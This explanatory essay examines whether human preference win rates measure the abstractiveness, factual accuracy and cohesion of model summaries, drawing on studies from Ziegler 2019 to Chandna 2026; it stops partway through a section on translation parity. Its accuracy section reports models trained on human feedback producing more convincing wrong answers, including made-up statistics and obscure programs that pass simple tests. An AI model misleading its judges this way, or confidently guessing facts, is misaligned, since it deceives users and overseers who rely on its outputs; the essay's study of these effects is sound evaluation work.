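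Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect enough high-quality human summaries to train a rival model, but a test needs far fewer. Zhang and colleagues commissioned 300 summaries, which would have cost about $1,200 at $4 each.

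## Do preferences measure abstractiveness?

In 2019, OpenAI trained a model whose summaries beat human references in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The model copied most of its sentences word for word from the source. Weak references partly explain these win rates, but the raters also seem to have favoured copying for its own sake.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

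The most common measure of abstractiveness is the share of a summary's word sequences that don't appear in the source. Researchers calculate it separately for single words, pairs of words and longer sequences, because a summary can use the source's words in a new order. They may also count how many sentences the summary copies whole.

Another measure uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the source, even if other words come in between. Dividing its length by the length of the summary shows how closely the summary follows the source.

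The invented Harwick article ends with this sentence:

> The council will hold a public meeting on 12 September to hear ideas for a replacement.

Suppose a summary contains this version:

> The council will host a public meeting on 12 September to collect ideas for a replacement.

Only "host" and "collect" are new, but the measures give very different results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
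| New words | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| New two-word sequences | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| New three-word sequences | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| New four-word sequences | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| New sentences | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Longest common subsequence (higher means more copying) | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |

Counting whole sentences misses light editing like this. Measuring by four-word sequences also makes the sentence look quite original, because changing one word can alter up to four of them.

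*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines several measures into one score, which is 1 minus the harmonic mean of the copied shares for sequences of one to four words and the longest-common-subsequence share. A summary that copies sentences in their original order scores 0%. The Harwick sentence scores about 37% before the paper's smoothing of the counts. The references in CNN/Daily Mail average 59.6% and those in XSum 87.8%.

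These measures only compare wording. "Harwick's mayor has resigned" would score as highly abstractive because almost none of it is in the article.

### OpenAI's 2019 experiment

Ziegler and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it separately on Reddit posts and on CNN/Daily Mail articles. Raters saw a text with four machine summaries and picked the best. For each dataset, the researchers used 60,000 of these choices to train a reward model, which they used to train the summarizer. They kept collecting choices during training so that raters would judge the summarizer's latest output. They did not use the human references in this training.

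To compare two systems, the researchers took 1,024 texts, had three raters pick the better summary of each, and counted the majority's choice as the winner. The raters had the same instructions as in training. The researchers also tested lead-3 and a version of GPT-2 trained to imitate the references.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model beats references | 96% | 84% |
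| Feedback model beats imitation model | 97% | 80% |
| Feedback model beats lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 beats references | 97% | 89% |

The paper gives the same two figures, 97% and 89%, for lead-3 against the references and for lead-3 against the imitation model, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. The figures against the references look right, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts them from the feedback model's results against lead-3 and the references.

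Ziegler and colleagues were worried by the feedback model's success against the references and examined its summaries. The model had copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. In the human-written references, by contrast, 98.9% of the sentences for Reddit and 96.7% of those for news were new, according to OpenAI's blog post about the experiment, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

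The researchers called the model a "smart copier" because it varied which sentences it copied. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time. When the article opened with a label and a colon, such as "Fully charged:", the rate fell to 1.4%. On Reddit, the model also skipped greetings such as "hello". But GPT-2 already skipped these openings before the feedback training, so the raters' choices may not have taught it this.

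The 96% win rate therefore can't establish that the feedback model writes better than people. Lead-3, which only copies sentences from the article, did slightly better against the same references. Raters who preferred a lead-3 summary to the reference were choosing one piece of human writing over another, and the same is true of nearly all the feedback model's news summaries. Selecting good sentences is a useful skill, but a preference for copied sentences is evidence about their human authors' writing. Developers can easily check for this problem by including lead-3 in the same test.

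### Why the raters chose copies

The researchers' first explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied from the source before feedback training, and raters rewarded those summaries because they were accurate. The instructions told raters to mark down information that was not in the source but did not tell them to mark down copying. For news articles, raters also had to penalise quotations that did not match the source exactly.

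This explains how the model learned to copy, but not why raters rejected the references. OpenAI's researchers thought the references were accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspected that raters in a hurry were using the shortcut "if the summary copies, then select it", because it is much quicker to see that a sentence appears in the source than to decide whether a paraphrase is correct.

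The experiment's design made it hard to detect raters who habitually favoured copying. The researchers usually needed answers within about 30 minutes, so some of a poor rater's answers might already have been used in training by the time Scale AI identified that person. Scale AI also built its control items from cases on which several trusted raters agreed. If those raters favoured copying, the controls would have tended to remove people who did not.

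Agreement rates give some support to the idea that the raters shared a habit. When people chose the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The paper's main text reports 46% as the rate between researchers and raters, but its appendix lists it as the rate between raters. The raters seem to have had more in common with each other than with the researchers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 38% figure has a margin of five points and the summaries came from GPT-2 before feedback training.

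The researchers' warning about grading a model with the raters who trained it applies to the feedback model but not to lead-3, which wasn't trained on the raters' choices. The raters must have preferred lead-3 to the references for other reasons, such as faults in the references or a liking for copied text.

Weak references are a good explanation for much of the news result. The experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study and OpenAI's more closely supervised raters in 2020 also scored lead-3 above the CNN/Daily Mail references.

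On Reddit posts, the raters' habits probably mattered more. In 2019, raters preferred the reference to the lead-3 summary only 3% of the time. In 2020, OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of more closely supervised raters and tested them on the same kind of pair. The larger model scored the reference higher in 56% of pairs and the smaller one in 63%. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 figures come from models rather than people, and OpenAI had removed very short references by then. Length may also have helped lead-3 in 2019, when the researchers cut its summaries to roughly 55 to 75 tokens, which is long for a "TL;DR". Still, the difference is large enough that better supervision probably explains much of it.

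The 2020 project also showed that training on preferences does not necessarily produce a model that copies its source text. Its larger feedback model, which also beat the Reddit references, overlapped with the posts slightly less than an imitation model of the same size did (46% against 49%, by a longest-common-subsequence measure based on pairs of words).

### The trade-off with accuracy

Accuracy gave the 2019 raters at least one good reason to like copied text. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries by each model on each dataset and counted those in which the source supported every statement. The table shows those counts beside the share of sentences that were new.

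| Model | New sentences, news | Accurate, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 96.3% | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | 83.6% | 19 of 30 | 96.9% | 8 of 30 |
| Imitation, then feedback | 69.6% | 20 of 30 | 94.0% | 11 of 30 |
| Feedback only | 2.5% | 29 of 30 | 29.0% | 26 of 30 |

The models that used more of their own words often made false statements by swapping names or combining sentences. Raters preferred the feedback-only model to the one trained on both imitation and feedback in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons. They may have been rewarding accuracy, copying or both, and a win rate can't separate the two when the most accurate model also copies the most. Comparisons with the references are more informative, because the researchers judged the references both accurate and original, and raters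 still rejected them.

These four models differ in their training as well as in how much they copy. Dreyer and colleagues isolated the effect of copying by making the same model copy more or less as it wrote. They used the summarization model BART and multiplied the probability of a possible summary by a penalty for every run of copied words. For a run of *n* words, the penalty is

2<sup>−*n*²/*h*²</sup>,

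where a smaller *h* discourages copying more strongly. With *h* set to 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight in a row divides it by 16. The researchers could also invert the penalty to reward copying.

Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether the source supported a randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. Three workers judged each sentence. For XSum, they saw the article with its opening sentence restored.

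| Setting | CNN/Daily Mail: abstractiveness | CNN/Daily Mail: supported | XSum: abstractiveness | XSum: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying (*h* = 2) | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| No adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Strong penalty (*h* = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Accuracy fell as each model copied less. In one example, an article reported that a panda cub had made its debut in a five-minute live stream. A lightly reworded summary got this right, but a more abstractive one said the cub had been born on the live stream.

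How many errors rewording introduces depends on the model. The researchers estimate that at 50% abstractiveness, the source would support 84.4% of sentences from the CNN/Daily Mail model but only 56.7% from the XSum model. The XSum model probably learned to add unsupported details from its reference summaries, which often contain facts missing from the shortened article. A better-trained model could reword more with fewer errors.

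Dreyer and colleagues also asked workers to compare the unadjusted summaries with those written under the mild penalty. For the CNN/Daily Mail model, workers found the more abstractive version more informative in 46.5% of cases and the unadjusted version in 36.5%; the rest were ties. They also slightly favoured the more abstractive version for coherence. For the XSum model, which copied little to begin with, most comparisons were ties, and the rest slightly favoured the unadjusted version.

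Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Instruct Davinci with freelance writers ended in a tie, and a large difference in copying had no clear effect on preference. About 92% of the words in the model's summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 81% for the freelancers. In ten pairs the researchers analysed by hand, the model sometimes copied a whole sentence, but the freelancers never did. The researchers had expected the freelancers' rewording to fit more facts into the same space, but raters saw no significant difference.

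Raters strongly preferred copies in one study, moderately preferred rewording in another, and showed no overall preference in a third, so a developer can't use a win rate to tell how abstractive a model is. A computer can measure abstractiveness directly in seconds.

### When copying is a fault

Copying is often harmless. A reader who wants to know what the Harwick council decided loses nothing if the summary uses the reporter's sentence. Reporters usually put the main point first, which is why lead-3 works well on news. Exact wording can also help when the source is a contract or an official warning.

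Some developers encourage copying for this reason. *BLooP* (2026) describes a way to make a language model reuse more word pairs from the source as it writes. This made the summaries somewhat less abstractive but more faithful, and human judges found no loss of readability.

Copying fails when no sentence in the source states the main point. If 20 customers each describe a different delay at a restaurant, a useful summary might say that service is slow, even though no customer wrote that. Copied sentences can also include unneeded detail or lose their context. The sentence "the nearest other public pool is in Denby", from the Harwick article, would be puzzling in a summary that hadn't mentioned Harwick's pool.

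Anyone who combines accuracy and abstractiveness into one score has to decide how much weight to give each. Dreyer and colleagues propose a weighted average in which accuracy counts twice as much as abstractiveness. The CNN/Daily Mail model scores 66.7 on this measure without adjustment and 74.7 under the strong penalty, although the share of unsupported sentences rises from about 9% to 23%. Someone who relied on the summaries for facts would reasonably prefer the version with the lower score.

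Whether copying is a fault thus depends on what the summary is for. But copying always matters if a developer claims that a model writes better than people, because the raters may have been judging the source author's writing rather than the model's.

### Paraphrase and synthesis in newer models

Newer models copy much less than OpenAI's 2019 model did. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 abstracts of scientific papers, along with short summaries that other researchers had written for annotated bibliographies. They used five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, to summarise the same abstracts.

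In the human summaries, 46% of words and 95% of three-word sequences did not appear in the abstract. For the models, the averages ranged from 33% to 40% of words and from 88% to 93% of three-word sequences. The human summaries were modestly more abstractive on every measure. Some of the gap may reflect knowledge instead of rewording, since the human writers had probably read the whole paper and could mention things that were not in the abstract. The models' summaries were also longer on average, which gave them more room to repeat the abstract.

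Training data still affects how much a model copies. In *SCURank* (2026), small models trained on summaries from several large models copied less than those trained on the standard data, but more than the large models or Zhang and colleagues' freelancers.

A model can also keep the structure of a source while changing its words. Liu and colleagues found that the five recent models in their study followed the order of the source more closely than human writers did and condensed it less. Both differences appeared in all five datasets they tested.

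Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, looked at meaning as well as wording. They divided human summaries into short statements and compared each with the passage it came from. One of their examples starts with a source that says investigators are trying to piece together what led to some deaths:

- *Paraphrase* keeps the same information: investigators are attempting to figure out how the deaths occurred.
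- *Generalisation* replaces details with a broader description: investigators are working on a case.
- *Conclusion* adds something that follows from the source but is not stated there: the deaths are a mystery.

Counts of new words can't distinguish these operations, because a paraphrase may use just as many new words as a conclusion. An annotator therefore hand-classified the statements in 45 summaries, each based on several news stories or business reviews. Between 56% and 65% of the statements were paraphrases, depending on the dataset. Generalisations and conclusions together made up 25% to 30%, and the annotator could not match the rest to a single passage. Generalisations were most common in the review summaries, where writers had to combine many customers' experiences.

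The researchers then checked how many statements in human summaries also appeared in models' summaries of the same documents. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reproduced 54% of the paraphrases, 34% of the generalisations and 31% of the conclusions. Llama 3 8B had almost the same results. PRIMERA, an older summarization model, reproduced 35% of the paraphrases and none of the conclusions.

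Zeweniuk and colleagues conclude from these figures only that the models do not often use generalisations or conclusions in the same way as the human writers. They say they cannot tell whether the models' summaries contain any. Liu and colleagues cite the study for a stronger claim, that human summaries consistently use deeper reasoning while models rely largely on sophisticated paraphrasing.

A model could draw a different but equally good conclusion and get no credit for it. In one example, the human summary said Democrats thought it was too soon to scale back a programme. The model's summary said they opposed the cuts because many families still depended on the programme, and the annotator did not count this as a match. Two people summarising the same documents might also agree more often on the main facts than on what to conclude from them, but the study did not compare human summaries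 with each other. To find out how much models synthesise, researchers would have to trace each statement in the models' summaries back to the source, as Zeweniuk and colleagues did for the human ones.

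## Do preferences measure factual accuracy?

When a model writes a sentence in its own words, a rater checking it has to find the relevant passage in the source and decide whether it supports each part of the sentence. Raters who are short of time may skip this, and they can't rely on the wording to reveal errors, since a false statement can be as fluent as a true one.

### One wrong figure

Suppose a model summarises the invented Harwick article like this:

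The council voted 6–3 to close the pool because it could not afford £1.6 million for a new roof. About 400 children take lessons there each week, and the nearest other public pool is eleven miles away.

The article gives the cost as £1.9 million, and everything else in the model's summary is right. To be sure of finding the error, a rater has to check at least six details: the decision, the vote, the reason, the cost, the number of children and the distance. Comparing the two summaries may not help, because Summary A, the reference, says only that a new roof "would cost too much", which doesn't conflict with the model's figure. The model's summary is also more specific, which a rater may take as a sign of accuracy.

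A simple formula shows how little such errors might cost a model. Suppose that the references contain no errors, and that raters choose the model's summary with probability *p* when they notice nothing wrong with it. A share *e* of the model's summaries contain an error, raters notice it with probability *d*, and anyone who notices it picks the reference. Then

win rate = *p*(1 − *ed*).

If *p* is 70%, *e* is 30% and *d* is 20%, the win rate is about 66%. A model that made no errors would win 70% of the time, so errors in three of every ten summaries lower the win rate by only about four points. Even if every summary contained an error, the model would win 56% of comparisons.

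### Overall scores and marked errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much different kinds of error affect people's overall scores. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Four language models did the tasks, and the datasets' human references served as a fifth system, for a total of 900 outputs.

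Two groups of Prolific workers judged the outputs, two at a time. One group marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance or refusing a reasonable request. An "inconsistency" error misrepresented information in the request, including the article if the task was to summarize one. A "factuality" error was a false statement, regardless of what the request said, and workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The other group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

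The researchers then used a Lasso regression to predict each output's overall score from its errors. The regression picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, which is a constant (here 0.01) times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how much the overall score falls when an output contains that type of error.

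Six of the ten types had some weight. Refusals had the most, and factuality and inconsistency errors had much less, although the paper shows the weights only in a chart, without printing their values. The four types with no weight were also the rarest, but rarity doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors. Workers marked refusals in only about 2% of outputs, but marked factuality and inconsistency errors in about 6% each.

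The people who gave overall scores may have noticed the false statements but not minded much, or may not have noticed them at all. The regression can't separate these explanations, but looking for errors seems to have made people count them more heavily. The workers who marked errors before giving an overall score gave scores that were more closely related to almost every type of error than the other group's scores were.

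The error marks themselves were imperfect. Workers agreed less about factuality than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance). They also had trouble judging factuality separately from other qualities. As a control, Hosking and colleagues included outputs that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated these lower than the output beside them more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked these outputs as factually wrong more often, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge each error.

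### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave five models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

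| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. For every 100 outputs in which the researchers found a factual error, crowdworkers marked about 57 when the tone was cautious, 21 when there was no instruction and 9 when the tone was assertive. Inconsistency errors followed the same pattern.

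The error rates are less certain than the finding that crowdworkers missed errors. The 300 checked outputs covered five settings, or about 60 each, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs and could easily be chance. The cautious outputs probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased. But these problems are unlikely to explain why crowdworkers missed so much more in confident text.

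Outputs that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a side-by-side test, people could therefore favor a model that states everything firmly over a careful human writer, both because its answers seem better and because people overlook its errors.

Training on preferences might teach a model to write more assertively. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

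### More approval for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes errors harder to spot. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training OpenAI used for its summarizers.) They chose two tasks with known right answers:

- *Reading comprehension.* A model answered a question about a passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 judges, whom the researchers hired through Upwork and screened in a trial round, had three minutes to decide which option was correct.
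- *Programming.* A model wrote a program to solve a problem. The ten judges, all students with experience in the programming language Python, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on test cases of their own.

The judges saw one output at a time, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training, and earned more for correct decisions. The time limit was tight for the reading task because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

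For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had no large set of human judgments, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, people had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of its problem's tests. The dataset had an average of 34 tests per problem.

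In all three cases, people approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The table shows how much approval rose and how often people approved an output when the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
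| Chatbot preferences (reading) | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues found that before training, the model sometimes argued for both options at once or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently for one option and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges thought to try.

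By contrast, when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct outputs, accuracy improved and people's approval of incorrect outputs rose much less.

### Faults in the training

The claim that ordinary training causes this has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious faults. Their critique appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

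In the reading task, the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check whether its answer was right, so a persuasive argument was the most reliable way to get a high score.

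Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used chatbot preferences. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read a text of that length, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

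They also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original decline depended on both the missing text and the older model or prompts.

According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, since people who evaluate models in practice also have limited information and the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the missing text. That omission matters because the paper had presented its training as standard practice.

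Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human judgments, retrain its programming model, or repeat its other reading experiment, though that experiment's reward model had the same flaw. They found that the study's code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They accept the general argument that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the study provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal training.

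The human judgments are still informative because the faults affected how the model learned to write, not how people judged its outputs. Even before the feedback training, screened and paid judges approved 30–47% of the wrong outputs in the comparison. They then approved far more of another set that was wrong on the same questions but more convincing. Approval can therefore rise without any gain in accuracy, whatever made the outputs convincing. However, the judges assessed single outputs, and in a side-by-side test, a second text that disagrees with the first might alert a rater to an error.

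### Support in the source and truth in the world

Faithfulness to the source and truth are separate standards, and they can give opposite answers:

| Statement about the Harwick pool | In the article? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 6–3 to close it. | Yes | Yes |
| Harwick has 21,000 people. | No | Yes, if the census agrees |
| Engineers quoted £1.9 million for a new roof. | Yes | No, if the reporter misheard |
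| The children will travel to Denby. | No | Nobody knows yet |

The choice of standard can also determine whether people or a model do better. Imagine 100 human summaries and 100 model summaries of error-free articles. The human writers know the subject and add 20 details in total that aren't in the articles, of which 18 are true. The model adds 10, of which 1 is true. The model does better if researchers count unsupported details (10 against 20), but the human writers do better if researchers count false ones (2 against 9).

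The XSum dataset probably contains a real case. The best model that Maynez and colleagues tested added unsupported content to slightly fewer summaries than the journalists did. But almost all of the model's additions were false, while most of the journalists' were probably true.

Hosking and colleagues' figures show a similar reversal across their three tasks. Crowdworkers marked inconsistency with the request in 8.1% of the outputs of one model, Falcon 40B, and 4.7% of the human references. They marked factual errors in 4.2% of Falcon's outputs and 8.3% of the references. Each system had only 180 outputs, so each difference is six or seven outputs and may be due to chance. The workers also missed many errors, as the second experiment showed.

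Checking whether the source supports a summary takes less work than checking whether the summary is true, because a rater needs only the source. Support is also the right standard for someone who needs to know what a document says, such as a lawyer summarising a witness statement. But it penalises writers who add true and useful context, and it misses mistakes that the summary repeats from the source. Checking truth avoids both problems but takes research that raters in a quick test have no time to do.

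When raters are asked only which text they prefer overall, each chooses their own criteria. One might see "a town of 21,000" as helpful background, while another might penalize it as made up. The win rate can't be used to tell which view had more influence on the result.

### More consistent summaries can lose

A model can become more faithful to its sources and still lose overall comparisons. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained four models to write summaries that their sources support. Each model wrote two similar summaries of a text, and two automatic measures scored each summary's consistency with the text. They kept the pairs where both measures agreed on which summary was more consistent, and trained the model to favour that summary.

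Ye and colleagues then compared the results on Reddit posts and XSum articles. A language model, ChatGPT-4o mini, judged 500 pairs per comparison for overall quality, including factuality, informativeness, coherence and legibility. The table gives the Reddit results. AlignScore is another automatic measure of how well a source supports a summary, and higher is better. "Preference-trained" models learned from human choices between summaries, but Ye and colleagues did not train a DeepSeek model that way.

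| Model | AlignScore before training | AlignScore after consistency training | AlignScore after preference training | Consistency-trained model's win rate against the original | Consistency-trained model's win rate against the preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 93.8 | 81.5 | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 43.4% | 39.2% |
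| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 89.1 | 90.9 | – | 40.8% | – |

Consistency training raised every model's AlignScore, but the judge preferred the other summaries in every row. On XSum, the consistency-trained models lost three of four comparisons with the originals. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the narrowest losses could be due to chance, but all three losses to preference-trained models are clear.

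Training on human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models. A second automatic measure, FactCC, fell for two of them and rose for GPT-J.

The judge's reasons suggest a trade-off between detail and consistency. Ye and colleagues found that the judge tended to prefer summaries with more detail, while the consistency-trained models left out details that they might get wrong. The researchers call the extra detail excessive, but some readers would reasonably want it. The losses show that the less consistent of two summaries can win when consistency is only one of several qualities, but they don't prove that the judge overlooked errors.

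The judge was a language model, ChatGPT, so people might have chosen differently. The researchers suspect that it favours preference-trained summaries because its own training had a similar aim. Automatic measures of consistency are also sometimes wrong.

### How often models guess

Researchers can test factual accuracy without collecting preferences. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, tests models with factual questions on more than 40 topics. At its launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

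The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + withheld answers).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60% of questions right, it answers 20% of all questions wrongly at a hallucination rate of 50%, and 1.6% at a rate of 4%.

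Leading models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, before it revised the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These two figures aren't strictly comparable with those for Google's models, but the revision is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

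A model can also produce polished work and still be unreliable about facts. GPT-5.6 Sol led all models in presentation quality on a separate test of long office projects, but on a factual quiz it almost always guessed when it didn't know the answer. Someone who saw only the presentation scores would have had no reason to suspect the guessing. This is only one model, though, and a factual quiz is a different task from summarising a document.

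### Preferences and accuracy usually go together

A high win rate may be some indirect evidence of accuracy, since people tend to prefer accurate texts. Raters in OpenAI's 2020 study favoured summaries without unsupported statements over those with many, and the errors that workers marked in Hosking and colleagues' study lowered overall scores.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between people's verdicts and whether the programs worked was 0.49. If half the programs worked and people approved half, that correlation would mean they were right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) and with one another (0.63). These people had ten minutes per program, could run the code and had to judge only whether it was correct. A holistic preference mixes accuracy with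 other qualities, so it would probably track accuracy less closely.

A correlation between people's verdicts and correctness across many outputs also doesn't show which of two systems is more accurate. Suppose that half of a model's programs are wrong, both before and after training, and that people approve 80% of the correct ones each time. In Wen and colleagues' study, the share of wrong programs that people approved rose from 29.6% before training to 47.9% afterwards. With those rates, the overall approval rate would rise from about 55% to 64%. Verdicts and correctness are positively correlated in both cases, but the nine-point gain comes entirely from people approving more of the wrong programs.

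Any correlation between preference and factual accuracy may also weaken as models improve. Part of it comes from people rejecting obviously bad outputs, such as a program that crashes or a summary that names the wrong town. Once a model stops making these mistakes, most of the remaining errors are ones people miss.

A win rate also doesn't show how many errors a model makes, since a model can beat a reference that contains three errors by making only two. Someone who relies on summaries of medical records needs to know how many errors they contain and how serious those errors are.

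In some tests, other qualities can't make up for inaccuracy. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test by the software company Harvey, in which judges check each piece of work against the source documents. A piece that meets every other criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. In a side-by-side preference test, the same piece could win on style.

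## Do preferences measure cohesion or variety?

A rater's ability to notice cohesion or variety depends on how much text the researchers show at once. A rater can catch a wrong figure by checking a single sentence against the source, but needs to see several sentences together to judge cohesion and several whole texts to judge variety.

### Cohesive ties

The linguists Halliday and Hasan set out the standard account of cohesion in 1976. As Abu-Ayyash and McKenny explain in *The flesh and the bones of cohesive devices*, its basic unit is the tie, a single link between two parts of a text. There are five kinds:

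- *Reference:* a word such as "it" or "there" points to something named elsewhere.
- *Substitution:* a stand-in replaces a word, as in "The old pool leaks. Harwick needs a new one."
- *Ellipsis:* the writer leaves out words that the reader can supply, as in "Six councillors voted for closure. Three voted against."
- *Conjunction:* a connective such as "but" or "so" relates two statements.
- *Lexical cohesion:* the writer repeats a word or uses a related one, such as "pool" and "swimming".

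As with the earlier example about September, ties alone don't make this text coherent:

> The Harwick pool needs a new roof. It is eleven miles from Denby. Denby has a pool too, so swimmers should bring a towel.

Here "it" refers to the pool, "Denby" and "pool" recur, and "so" joins two statements. The next example has no pronouns, connectives or repeated words, yet most readers will follow it:

> Rain came through the roof. Engineers quoted £1.9 million. Swimming lessons end in September.

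Readers infer that the quote was for repairs and that nobody could pay it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe coherence in terms of such relationships between sentences, such as when one gives the reason for another. They note that people look for a connection even when there is none. A reader who is told that a man took a train to Istanbul and that he likes spinach may start to wonder about a spinach shortage in France.

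Halliday and Hasan held that ties alone make a group of sentences a text. Giora (1985) argued instead that cohesion is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. The Harwick examples support Giora, although Halliday and Hasan might count a loose tie between "roof" and "engineers" in the second one.

### What rating forms ask

The seven-point "coherence" scale in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project mainly measured readability. It ran from 1 for a summary that was impossible to understand to 7 for one that was perfectly clear, and its instructions also required a summary to be "free of English errors". A rater could defend a high score for the example about Denby and the towel, since each sentence is clear and grammatical. Another might mark it down because the instructions mention summaries whose message is hard to make out.

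The summaries were also too short to test cohesion properly. Stiennon and colleagues limited them to 48 tokens, or roughly 36 words, which is enough for two or three sentences with only one or two links between them. None of the six criteria for their side-by-side test covered links between sentences. The models' wins over the Reddit references are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could write a longer cohesive text.

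### The dispute over human parity in translation

Research on translation shows how much text length can matter. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for the human ones.

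Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence with one translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers had commissioned new human translations because the ones supplied with the test set contained errors. Each set of translations received at least 1,827 ratings.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
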